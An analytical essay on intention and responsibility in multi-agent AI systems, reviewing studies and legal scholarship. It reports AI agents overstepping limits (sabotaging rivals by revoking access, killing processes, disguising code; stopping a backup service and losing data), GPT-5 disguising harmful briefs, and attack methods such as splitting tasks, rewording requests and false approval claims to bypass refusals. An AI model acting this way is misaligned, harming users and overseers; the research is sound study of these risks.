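Differences between a group and its members are therefore not enough; we also need a reason to think that the group pursues something. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group is an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts what it does. The paper compares a detailed causal model, which contains every member, with a simpler one that contains only the group. The simpler model is valid if it gives the same results as the detailed one when an experimenter changes something about the members. The group must also respond to some changes, because we could describe even a rock as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

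Kenton and colleagues left open why we may describe an actor and critic as one agent that seeks reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is valid in this sense for a simple version of the actor-critic system. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent that adapts to changes elsewhere if none of its members ever adapts to them.

They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They used the levels from before the change as a baseline.

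| How each country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Chooses the level with the greatest total benefit, with payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 95.0% lower |
| Takes the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 9.3% higher |

The same citizens form something close to an agent under the first two rules but not under the third. The third result partly reflects chance, since nobody can predict which citizen will decide. But it supports the idea that a group's unity depends much more on how the group combines its members' contributions than on how similar the members are.

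We can test the ticket system in the same way. If we tell the orchestrator that the build no longer needs the space, the tickets should stop. If a different process locks the files, the system should stop that process instead. If both predictions hold, the claim that the system intended to remove whatever blocked the space correctly predicts behavior that we could not predict from any one subagent's context. We could also add the inventory entry to the ticket. If the second subagent then refused and the system looked for space elsewhere, the system would be able to use information held by its parts. If the system sent the same ticket to one subagent after another until one complied, it would be trying to stop the process despite the backups, and the case against it would be much stronger.

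Even then, someone who had read the program's rule could make the same predictions without mentioning a group intention. Saying "the system intended it" is most useful when nobody knows in such detail how the system works, or when agents can replace each other so freely that the plan survives the loss of any of them. In an ordinary orchestrated system, the orchestrator reads the reports, chooses the next step and replaces subagents that fail. The whole system may well pass the test, but mostly because the orchestrator coordinates it, so it is more informative to say that the orchestrator had the plan.

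The ticket system has no such member. Even if the team replaced every subagent, the next locked file would produce the same kind of ticket. To prevent another stop, the team has to change the rule that turns obstacles into tickets, or make the program check the inventory first.

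## The view that nobody intended the harm, and whether responsibility then disappears

The ticket system stopped the backup service because doing so served a goal, even though no agent in the system had the whole plan. Other harms serve no goal at any level, and on this view nobody intended them.

The lost data in the backup case is one example, although it resulted from a single step the subagent took deliberately. Anthropic's flooded job queue is a purer example, because the harm came from very many steps, each nearly harmless by itself.

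The agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. For a single agent, this comes to 108,000 requests an hour and is a reasonable way to catch the next free place. When all the agents did it, in the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted only about one job for every 20,500 requests.

The congestion was unintended by every test of intention. Each agent sent frequent requests to get its jobs accepted, and the requests would have worked better without the congestion. If the queue had cleared, no agent would have tried to clog it again. Treating the group as one agent doesn't reveal an intention either, since a single agent in charge of all the jobs would have gained nothing by competing with itself.

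We would have to change this verdict if an agent had sent requests in order to crowd out the others. Anthropic reports no reasoning of that kind, and we could check for it by giving one agent a guaranteed place. If it then stopped sending requests, it had been sending them only to get its own jobs accepted.

No agent here has a harmful goal that training could remove, so the remedy has to change how the agents interact. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, although it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. The operator could also limit how often each agent may ask.

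### Which harms in the migration experiment were means

In Anthropic's migration experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different language. The case looks similar at first, because the tasks were legitimate but incompatible and no agent had planned the conflict.

The agents then disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down each other's processes, and disguised some of their code as a rival's. To decide which harms were means to an end, we can ask of each one whether the agent's plan would have worked as well without it.

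| Harm | Was it a means? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The clash between the three tasks | No | It made every agent's task harder |
| Locking a rival out | Yes | It stopped the rival from replacing the agent's version |
| Shutting down a rival's processes | Yes | It kept the rival's version from running |
| Disguising code | Yes | It protected the agent's work from its rivals |
| Making the program unusable | No | It served no agent, though at least one foresaw it |

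A program that shuts down a rival's process whenever that process restarts fits Bratman's third mark of intention almost literally. The agents' written reasoning also suggests intent. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. An agent running on Opus 4.8 later wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

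"The harm" could refer to the conflict, which nobody intended, or to the sabotage, which was intentional. The conflicting instructions don't fully explain the sabotage, because different models responded to them differently. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

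### Risky agents without intentions

If nobody intended a harm, we can still ask who should have prevented it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would make this the main legal question about AI. They assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. Many laws make liability depend on intention, so a company that replaced an employee with a program might escape liability.

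They propose two remedies. Where the law requires intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, courts should apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. In both cases, the people and companies behind the program are liable. Those who use it are responsible for what it does on their behalf, those who design, train or supervise it are liable if they do so carelessly, and those who host it for others must make it reasonably safe if they could foresee harm.

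Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. They think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing.

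This may seem unfair, since the law often judges people by what they actually knew or meant. Ayres and Balkin answer that such standards exist mainly to protect human liberty, which a program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of a defendant's mental state in prosecutions for threats, partly because people who fear breaking the law by mistake may not say things they have a right to say.

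The argument from liberty is better than the accompanying premise that such agents lack intentions. The agents in the migration experiment made plans, defended them and adjusted them, which is all that Bratman's marks of intention require. But the argument from liberty would apply even if they had intentions, so the proposal does not need the premise.

The presumption that agents intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions is more of a problem. It implies that a subagent that could foresee the loss of the data intended that loss, and that Bratman's strategic bomber intended the deaths he foresaw. This may do little harm as a legal fiction for deciding who pays, but it is useless for deciding what to repair, because it treats foreseen side effects as if they were means.

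In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular doctrine, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. Factors like these could distinguish the sabotage from the congestion, which a general presumption would not do if both were foreseeable.

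### Many hands

An objective standard still has to apply to somebody. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson rejected two common answers. One puts the responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, although that person may have had little control over what subordinates did. The other puts it on the organisation or on everyone in it, which hides the difference between those who contributed a great deal and those who contributed almost nothing. He argued that we should hold individuals responsible for their own contributions, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. He also did not accept an official's excuse that someone else would have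 done the same in their place. That excuse would apply to any subagent, since an orchestrator can replace it in seconds.

AI adds more parties who could be responsible for a harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a harmful action back through the tools, agent, user, operator and developer, and finds that none of them is obviously responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that responsibility becomes more diffuse when agents trigger each other's behaviour.

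Thompson's approach still works for the people in the chain. In the queue case, we can ask the operator why there was no limit on requests, and ask the developer whether anyone had tested many copies of the model on a shared resource. Either could have carelessly contributed to the congestion without intending it. Responsibility is harder to find when many people are involved, but that doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

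They do, however, make responsibility laundering possible, which means dividing or delegating a harmful act so that no party seems answerable for the whole. This can happen on purpose, half-knowingly, or without anyone wanting it.

### Splitting a task to hide its purpose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the deliberate version. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude orchestrated the attacks and divided them into technical tasks for Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the subagents did not have the wider context.

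Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators did the rest, including approving the move to active attacks and the use of stolen credentials, and deciding what data to take. These decisions matter much more for intent than the percentages, because they show that the operators had the plan and controlled its progress.

Splitting the work hid its purpose from the subagents. It is less clear what the orchestrating instances of Claude understood, since the attackers' software kept track of the campaign and combined results across sessions. But the people who split the work still knew its purpose, and splitting it hides their intent only as long as investigators look at the pieces separately.

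### Delegating to avoid giving the order

Delegation can also make people more willing to cheat when they have no elaborate plan. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

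| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice did so, and their results were very similar.

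The dial resembles "free the space however you can". Someone who turns it towards profit never tells the machine to lie, but the machine can only earn more than the true rolls are worth by reporting false ones. Some participants may have missed this, but those who saw it accepted false reports as the way to get the money. Many of them therefore probably intended the cheating, and using the dial let them avoid saying so. Vagueness doesn't fully explain the cheating, though, because honesty also fell when people had to write out every false report as a rule, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

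The experiments do not show that people generally ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference in the die-roll task and a small one in a tax-declaration game. In the tax game, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, on average, and human agents 85.0 per cent.

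The agents' responses differed much more. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, human agents obeyed 42 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently, but that is no reason to expect people to be more honest when they set the dial.

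In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing a dishonest agent this way is the human equivalent of an orchestrator picking a subagent because of the subagent's record of stopping services.

### Training that favours not asking

Responsibility can also disappear without anyone wanting to avoid it, if training rewards an orchestrator for results and nobody checks how its subagents got them.

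Published training methods mostly fit this description. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys the field and gives Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Its reward is

*r* = *r*ₚₑᵣf + λ₁*r*ₚₐᵣₐₗₗₑₗ + λ₂*r*fᵢₙᵢₛₕ

The first term measures task success, the second rewards real gains in speed from parallel work, and the third rewards the orchestrator when its subagents finish. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only task success counts by the end.

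*E³-Orch* (2026) trains the orchestrator but not the subagents. It rewards task performance and well-formed plans, and penalises cost. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator receives results from finished subagents, and an evaluator assigns a reward when the whole task ends. None of these rewards directly measures whether a subagent used an acceptable method.

We can work out when such a reward would favour asking. Suppose a finished task earns 1, and asking a subagent how it plans to proceed costs *c*. With probability *p*, the plan is one that the orchestrator would reject, in which case it has a chance *q* of finding an acceptable alternative. An orchestrator that asks can expect

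1 − *p*(1 − *q*) − *c*

An orchestrator that doesn't ask gets 1, unless the evaluator notices the bad method and withholds the reward. If the evaluator notices with probability *d*, the orchestrator can expect 1 − *pd*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if

*d* > (1 − *q*) + *c*/*p*

If the evaluator never looks at methods, *d* is zero and asking is never worthwhile. With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, asking is worthwhile only if the evaluator catches more than 60 per cent of bad methods. If only one plan in 50 is bad, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so even a perfect evaluator would not make asking worthwhile. A larger penalty for bad methods would lower the threshold, but somebody has to decide to include one.

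An orchestrator trained this way could stop asking without reasoning about what it might learn. That would not be wilful blindness, which requires a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. The developer who chose the reward, however, could have predicted this effect fairly easily.

There is little evidence that this happens. The published rewards support the premise, as does Zhang's finding that only two of the 84 works in the survey's collection attach any reward or credit to individual messages. A question an orchestrator asks or leaves out will therefore rarely get separate feedback. But none of these works reports an orchestrator that learned not to ask, and Zhang notes that the public material on OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents does not disclose whether the companies train models to coordinate other agents. A direct test would train two copies of an orchestrator on the same tasks,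 with an evaluator that checks methods for only one of them, and compare how often they ask.

Some evidence suggests that finished models behave as if delegation reduced their responsibility. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, both alone and with a subagent available. With a subagent, refusals fell from 57 to 18 per cent for Qwen3-Max and from 41 to 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper reports that refusals fell substantially in four models, but its figures show a fall in three and a rise in the other three. When the subagents also had tools, all six models refused less often than they did alone.

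Besides delegating, the orchestrators were under pressure to finish, unlike the models working alone. Without that pressure, the share of tasks that DeepSeek passed on with the harmful purpose intact fell from 65 to 29 per cent. With a warning that every subagent's actions would be traced back to the orchestrator, the share fell to 6 per cent, as we would expect if the model had been treating delegated harm as someone else's responsibility.

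The same warning backfired with GPT-5. Its refusals fell from 29 to 20 per cent, and the share of tasks that its subagent fully carried out rose from 37 to 53 per cent (from 18 tasks to 26). Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 put more effort into making its briefs look harmless. If so, telling an orchestrator that it will be held responsible can lead it to disguise harmful requests. The experiment does not show that rewards for results caused the behaviour, because Ying and colleagues did not train the models.

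### Whom people blame

Dividing a system into parts can also change how much blame its user receives. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, the system had a language model that planned the steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

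| What the user asked for | User | Language model | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, with no method specified | 28 | 70 | 79 |
| Money from hacking bank accounts | 93 | 48 | 50 |

The participants cared who had chosen the hacking. When the user chose it, they put most of the blame on the user, who was furthest from the act. When the AI chose it, they blamed the tool somewhat more than the language model, even though the model had directed it step by step. Under the law of innocent agency, we would look first at the language model, which did the planning.

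More worryingly, participants blamed the user less for an open request when the description split the AI system in two. The user's average blame score was 50 with a single system and 28 with a divided one, although the request was much the same. Anyone who wanted to look less responsible might therefore benefit just by describing their system as several agents. The effect didn't appear when the user had ordered the hacking.

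Different groups of participants gave the two scores, and they knew from the stories exactly what each party had done, which investigators of real incidents rarely know. The ratings also measure blame rather than intent. A low score for a user who innocently asked for money may be quite reasonable, but a difference that depends on how many parts the machine has is hard to justify.

Blame also depended on whether a human or an AI gave the instruction. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack bank accounts, participants gave the AI a blame score of 26, about half what they gave a human user who made the same open-ended request of an AI.

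### Who answers for an agent's acts now

The law does not hold an AI agent liable, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rules about employers and employees therefore apply only by analogy, and claims usually concern what the user, operator or developer did.

Contract law is the most settled area. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Courts have also been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent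 misrepresentation, without asking what the chatbot intended.

California has enacted a similar rule. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system have not been able to argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the rule does not make them automatically liable for a harm that nobody intended.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers lost data, but not data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the software team that lost its backups. The team would probably have to rely on its contract with the supplier or prove negligence.

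Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers liability for the developers of AI models especially incomplete. Some agents may have no identifiable owner, and making them legal persons would not necessarily help. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers could function as legal persons because the law could find, question and replace the human officeholders who acted for them.

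Even an agent with an owner can be hard to trace. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe a misconfigured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. The victim can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it. The company that hosts the model has the account records but cannot easily tell which of its many sessions caused the trouble. Strict liability does little to help the victim in this situation, because the victim doesn't know whom to sue.

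### What is lost if nobody asks about intent

These rules let a court assign liability without deciding what any agent intended, so the question of intent is largely unnecessary for compensation. A team that has lost a week of data needs someone who can pay. Liability also gives a developer a financial reason to find out what went wrong, so the courts may not need to.

But in practice, an objective standard often depends on the agent's intent. Suppose that after the first loss, the developer gives every backup service a clear name, which helps only if the subagent didn't know what it was stopping. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care before the next loss, a court has to know whether the subagent knew what it was stopping the first time.

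The intentions of the people involved matter too. The operators behind GTG-1002 and a careless software team might cause equally expensive damage, but few people would want to treat them alike. Ayres and Balkin also treat deliberate harm differently, since they would apply the ordinary law of intention to a person who writes a prompt to defame someone. To distinguish a person who divided a task to hide its purpose from one who divided it to save time, investigators need to establish what information each agent had and who decided what to give it.

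Liability usually begins with damage, but intent can be visible before any damage occurs. In some of Anthropic's migration runs with its Mythos models, an agent ended a conflict with other agents by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. If the program still works and everyone has their access back, a court may have little to compensate. But the developer has learned that the model will lock out other agents to finish a task, and should want to correct that before the model does it where the harm is harder to undo.

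## How much of a task's purpose reaches the agent that carries it out

Which of the four views fits a case often depends on what the subagent knew. A subagent that had no way to learn that the process was the backup service is like the porter with the stranger's suitcase, while one that knew has a share in the plan. So it matters how much information a handover normally conveys.

An ordinary subagent depends on its brief for anything specific to the job. In its developer guide, Anthropic advises putting any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs directly in the brief. It does not list the purpose of the work or the things to avoid, though "decisions" could cover them.

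An orchestrator can lose a task's purpose by rewriting the goal as routine work, so that "make the build pass" becomes "delete old files". It can shorten a warning until the warning no longer forbids anything. It can also divide a task so that each subagent sees only its own part, which may not look risky. Attackers sometimes do this deliberately, but it also happens when nobody is trying to hide anything.

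### The backup case through three handovers

Suppose this time the team warns the orchestrator about the backups, and the system has three layers of subagents. The first makes a plan, the second chooses files, and the third runs commands. The wording below is invented.

| Writer and reader | Text |
|---|---|
| The team to the orchestrator | "Make the nightly build pass. The server is short of space. Do not interrupt the backups, because we have no other copy of this week's work." |
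| The orchestrator to the planning subagent | "The build needs another 200 GB on the server. Work out how to free it. Be careful with the backups." |
| The planning subagent to the file subagent | "Free 200 GB by deleting old files. Check whether this affects the backups if you can." |
| The file subagent to the command subagent | "Delete the files on this list. If a process has locked them, stop it and try again." |

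No agent lied, and each text is a natural way to shorten the one above it. The first handover turned a prohibition into advice and dropped the reason for it. The second left out the build and made the advice optional. The third left out the backups, perhaps because the file subagent had checked that its list contained no backup files and thought no other check was required.

The command subagent then stops the service without knowing that the backups matter. The orchestrator knows that they matter but not that anyone will stop a process. The file subagent intends to have any process holding the locks stopped. This conditional purpose covers the service, although the file subagent does not know what the service is. The orchestrator does not intend the stop, because it never considered it, but it was careless when it turned a clear prohibition into "be careful".

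Information also gets lost as reports pass back to the user. The command subagent's report may leave out the stop, and Anthropic warns that the main agent may summarise a report again before the user sees it.

### Prohibitions that turn into advice

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem constraint drift. A constraint drifts when it stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in their instructions. In one of the paper's illustrations, a ban on deleting files outside one part of a program turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. In another, permission to read a system's settings becomes permission to edit them.

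*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulated office tasks with no attacker. In a typical task, the goal is to send a summary before a deadline, but the security team has not yet approved it. One model call reviews the full record and identifies the missing approval. Another writes the handover, and a third, the executor, chooses an action without seeing the full policy. The reviewer identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 episodes.

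| What the handover did with the restriction | Restriction weakened or lost | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Put a plan or deadline ahead of it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

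The weakened handovers often still mentioned the problem. In one example, the handover described the missing approval as a formality, and the executor acknowledged that it was missing but asked to send the summary anyway. An agent can therefore have a fact in its context without it affecting what the agent does. An instruction like "Be careful with the backups" may likewise have no effect.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 of the handovers by stating that the action must not go ahead, which condition was unmet, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a related comparison, stating only that the action must stop cut the rate from 81.2 per cent to zero, whereas stating only the unmet condition left it at 73.4 per cent. The executors mainly needed to know what the unmet condition meant they should do. For the backup case,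 a repaired brief could be short: "Do not stop the backup service until the team confirms that it has another copy. If you can't free the space otherwise, report back."

These rates don't measure how often ordinary orchestrators weaken a restriction, because the experimenters introduced each kind of weakening deliberately. They also told the executor to treat the handover as authoritative and not to stop just because of a caveat. An executor without those instructions might take a caveat more seriously.

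A good outcome does not prove that the agent received the information, either. When Sun and colleagues left the damaged handovers unchanged and asked the executor to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 per cent, but the next agent to work from the same text would still have a damaged record.

The way agents are connected also affects what reaches them. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) planted an identifier at one point in a team of agents and recorded how far it travelled. On average it got 94 per cent of the way with the best of four models and 63 per cent with the worst. The pattern of connections explained between 7 and 40 per cent of the variation. Constraints were especially likely to be lost where one agent combined reports from several others, because it tended to drop a condition that only one of them had passed on. If three subagents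 suggest files to delete and a fourth mentions the backups, the fourth report is the most likely to be dropped. The test required the identifier to survive word for word, though, whereas a purpose can be paraphrased without being lost.

### Dividing a harmful request among specialists

In other experiments the request is harmful from the start. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams on harmful tasks in three environments: a web browser, a desktop computer and a programming sandbox. It compared 13 arrangements and six models, although only two models ran in all three environments. It recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused after delegating, or completed the task. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the remaining runs, agents took some harmful action but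 did not finish the task.

| Environment | Arrangement | Refused while planning | Refused during execution | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Single agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Browser | Orchestrator and one executor | 94.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Browser | Orchestrator and two specialists | 40.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% |
| Browser | Orchestrator and four specialists | 45.0% | 2.0% | 31.0% |
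| Programming | Single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Programming | Orchestrator and one executor | 53.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% |
| Programming | Orchestrator and two specialists | 14.4% | 35.6% | 25.6% |
| Programming | Orchestrator and four specialists | 25.6% | 31.9% | 17.5% |
| Desktop | Single agent | 68.2% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Desktop | Orchestrator and one executor | 65.9% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Desktop | Orchestrator and two specialists | 75.0% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
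| Desktop | Orchestrator and four specialists | 63.6% | 20.5% | 9.1% |

Delegating to one executor made the browser system safer but the programming system more dangerous. Going from two specialists to four reduced harmful completions in programming but doubled them on the desktop, from two of 44 tasks to four.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increases mostly to fragmentation, since each specialist receives an isolated instruction and nobody assesses the whole. That probably explains part of the result, but not why refusals fell at the planning stage. The orchestrator had received the user's entire request and had not yet handed anything over, so no context had been lost. With two browser specialists, it still refused much less often than the single agent did. Having subagents to assign work to seems to have made the model less likely to refuse, as it did for some of the models Ying and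 colleagues tested.

The refusals during execution are better evidence of what reached the subagents. With two specialists, the subagents refused 2 of the 60 browser tasks that got past planning, 57 of the 137 programming tasks and 5 of the 11 desktop tasks. These differences don't seem to depend only on how readily an instruction reveals its purpose. A single mouse click reveals less than an instruction to fill in a form, which may itself reveal less than a piece of code, yet the desktop subagents refused nearly half their tasks, although there were only 11.

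The safest way to connect the agents also depended on the environment. With four browser specialists, the rate of harmful completions was 31 per cent under an orchestrator, 16 per cent in a chain where each agent passed its output to the next, and 7 per cent among peers who communicated directly. In programming, the chain had the highest rate, at 42.5 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent under an orchestrator and 20.6 per cent among peers. Hagag and colleagues suggest that peers can see the whole goal and refuse it, while in a chain of designer, programmer, reviewer and tester, a harmful request arrives looking like an ordinary specification.

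Giving every agent the full history of actions, observations and reasoning clearly reduced harmful completions in only one of six combinations, which suggests that missing context was not the main problem. That reduction was among programming peers, from 20.6 to 15.0 per cent. Under an orchestrator, the same change raised harmful completions from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent. In the browser, sharing the history with specialists running on Llama 70B, an older open model, raised them from 35 to 45 per cent.

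Newer models largely resisted. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the programming tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7 per cent of the browser tasks. By contrast, Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 9 per cent alone to 40 per cent with two specialists. On the desktop, however, simple delegation made even the stronger models more vulnerable. Hagag and colleagues infer that models with better safety training can detect harmful intent from partial context. That may be right, but a low completion rate doesn't show which agent recognised the harm. If an orchestrator refuses every harmful request, its subagents' ability to recognise harm isn't tested.

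### Rewording, refusal and claims of approval

Delegation can change the wording of a request, add a planner that may refuse it, and suggest to the executor that someone has already approved it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to measure these changes separately. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, each in an explicit version and one that looked like routine operational work. They sent each scenario to an executor three times under each of five conditions. The planner was Claude Haiku 4.5, or GPT-4o-mini when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the executor. The table shows how often each executor complied.

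| Request | Route to the executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Direct | 8.9% | 43.3% | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Reworded | Direct | 23.3% | 64.4% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Reworded | Through the planner | 27.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.6% |
| Explicit | Through the planner, with a claim of approval | 37.8% | 31.1% | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| Reworded | Through the planner, with a claim of approval | 38.9% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 8.9% |

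Gemini looked like the safest model when it received explicit requests directly, with a compliance rate of 8.9 per cent. The rate rose to 38.9 per cent when the Claude planner passed it reworded requests with a claim of approval. Rewording accounts for about 14 points of that rise, the planner for 4 and the claim of approval for 11. When Gemini was also the planner, compliance reached 75.6 per cent.

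GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3 per cent of requests at both ends of the comparison because two large effects cancelled out. Rewording the requests raised compliance by 21 points, and the planner lowered it by 23. Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner protects mainly by refusing, but it refused only 8.9 per cent of reworded requests, too few to explain most of the 23-point fall. Refusal did matter a great deal for explicit requests, where GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3 per cent of cases when the planner refused and 78.6 per cent when it wrote out steps. The second figure is hard to interpret, though, because the requests the planner did not refuse may have been ones that most models would accept.

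Liu and colleagues told the executor, in one sentence of its instructions, that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. This claim raised compliance for Gemini and DeepSeek, made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini and lowered compliance for Claude. In a sceptical version, they told the executor to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60 to 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 60 to 23.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Removing the claim of approval did not make GPT-4o-mini more careful. It complied in 70 per cent of cases with a neutral version that mentioned neither approval nor evaluation.

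The effect of rewording is the best supported of these results. When Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios from published tests, it appeared again for Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, but not for Claude. The rates depend on which model graded the answers, and in a smaller sample GPT-4o-mini's increase from rewording disappeared with a different grader. The executors were small models that wrote text without using tools, so their compliance shows willingness but not ability to carry out the tasks.

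A claim of approval passes on a conclusion without the facts behind it. If a brief states that someone has checked the clean-up plan, the subagent has some reason to believe that someone looked into what was locking the files. Stopping the process is then less careless than it would be without that assurance, and if nobody made the check, more of the blame belongs to the orchestrator that claimed it. The danger is greatest in handovers like those of Sun and colleagues, which left a missing approval for the next agent. The orchestrator then counts on the subagent to check, the subagent assumes that the orchestrator already has, and nobody looks. It would help here to keep the information that *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, lists as needed after a handover, including the sender's identity, the origin of the information, the context of the task and what the sender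 had authority to permit.

A hidden orchestrator removes some of this information by design. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The other agents received the hidden orchestrator's edits as updates to team policy. When the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, all 125 groups found at least one error under all three arrangements. In a separate discussion task, hidden orchestration raised a score that Fukui calls dissociation, which combines the share of private monologue with counts of certain keywords.

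Neither result reveals much about lost purpose. Every agent had the full specification, so the experiment hid the coordinator but not the reason for the work. The review scoring was also too lenient to detect small differences, since relevant keywords appeared in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors. The set-up does illustrate a practical problem: a subagent can't question an orchestrator it doesn't know about and may mistake the orchestrator's preferences for official rules.

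### What a missing refusal shows about intent

Hagag's and Liu's experiments begin with someone who wants to cause harm, and they measure whether the agents recognise this and refuse. In the backup case, the request is harmless, and the harmful step comes up only when the subagent finds the locked files. A model that is excellent at refusing harmful requests might still stop a backup service to finish a harmless one. We therefore can't treat 38 or 3 per cent as the chance that a well-meaning orchestrator's subagent will do damage. Sun and colleagues' office tasks are closer to the backup case, because the request is legitimate and only a restriction makes the action wrong.

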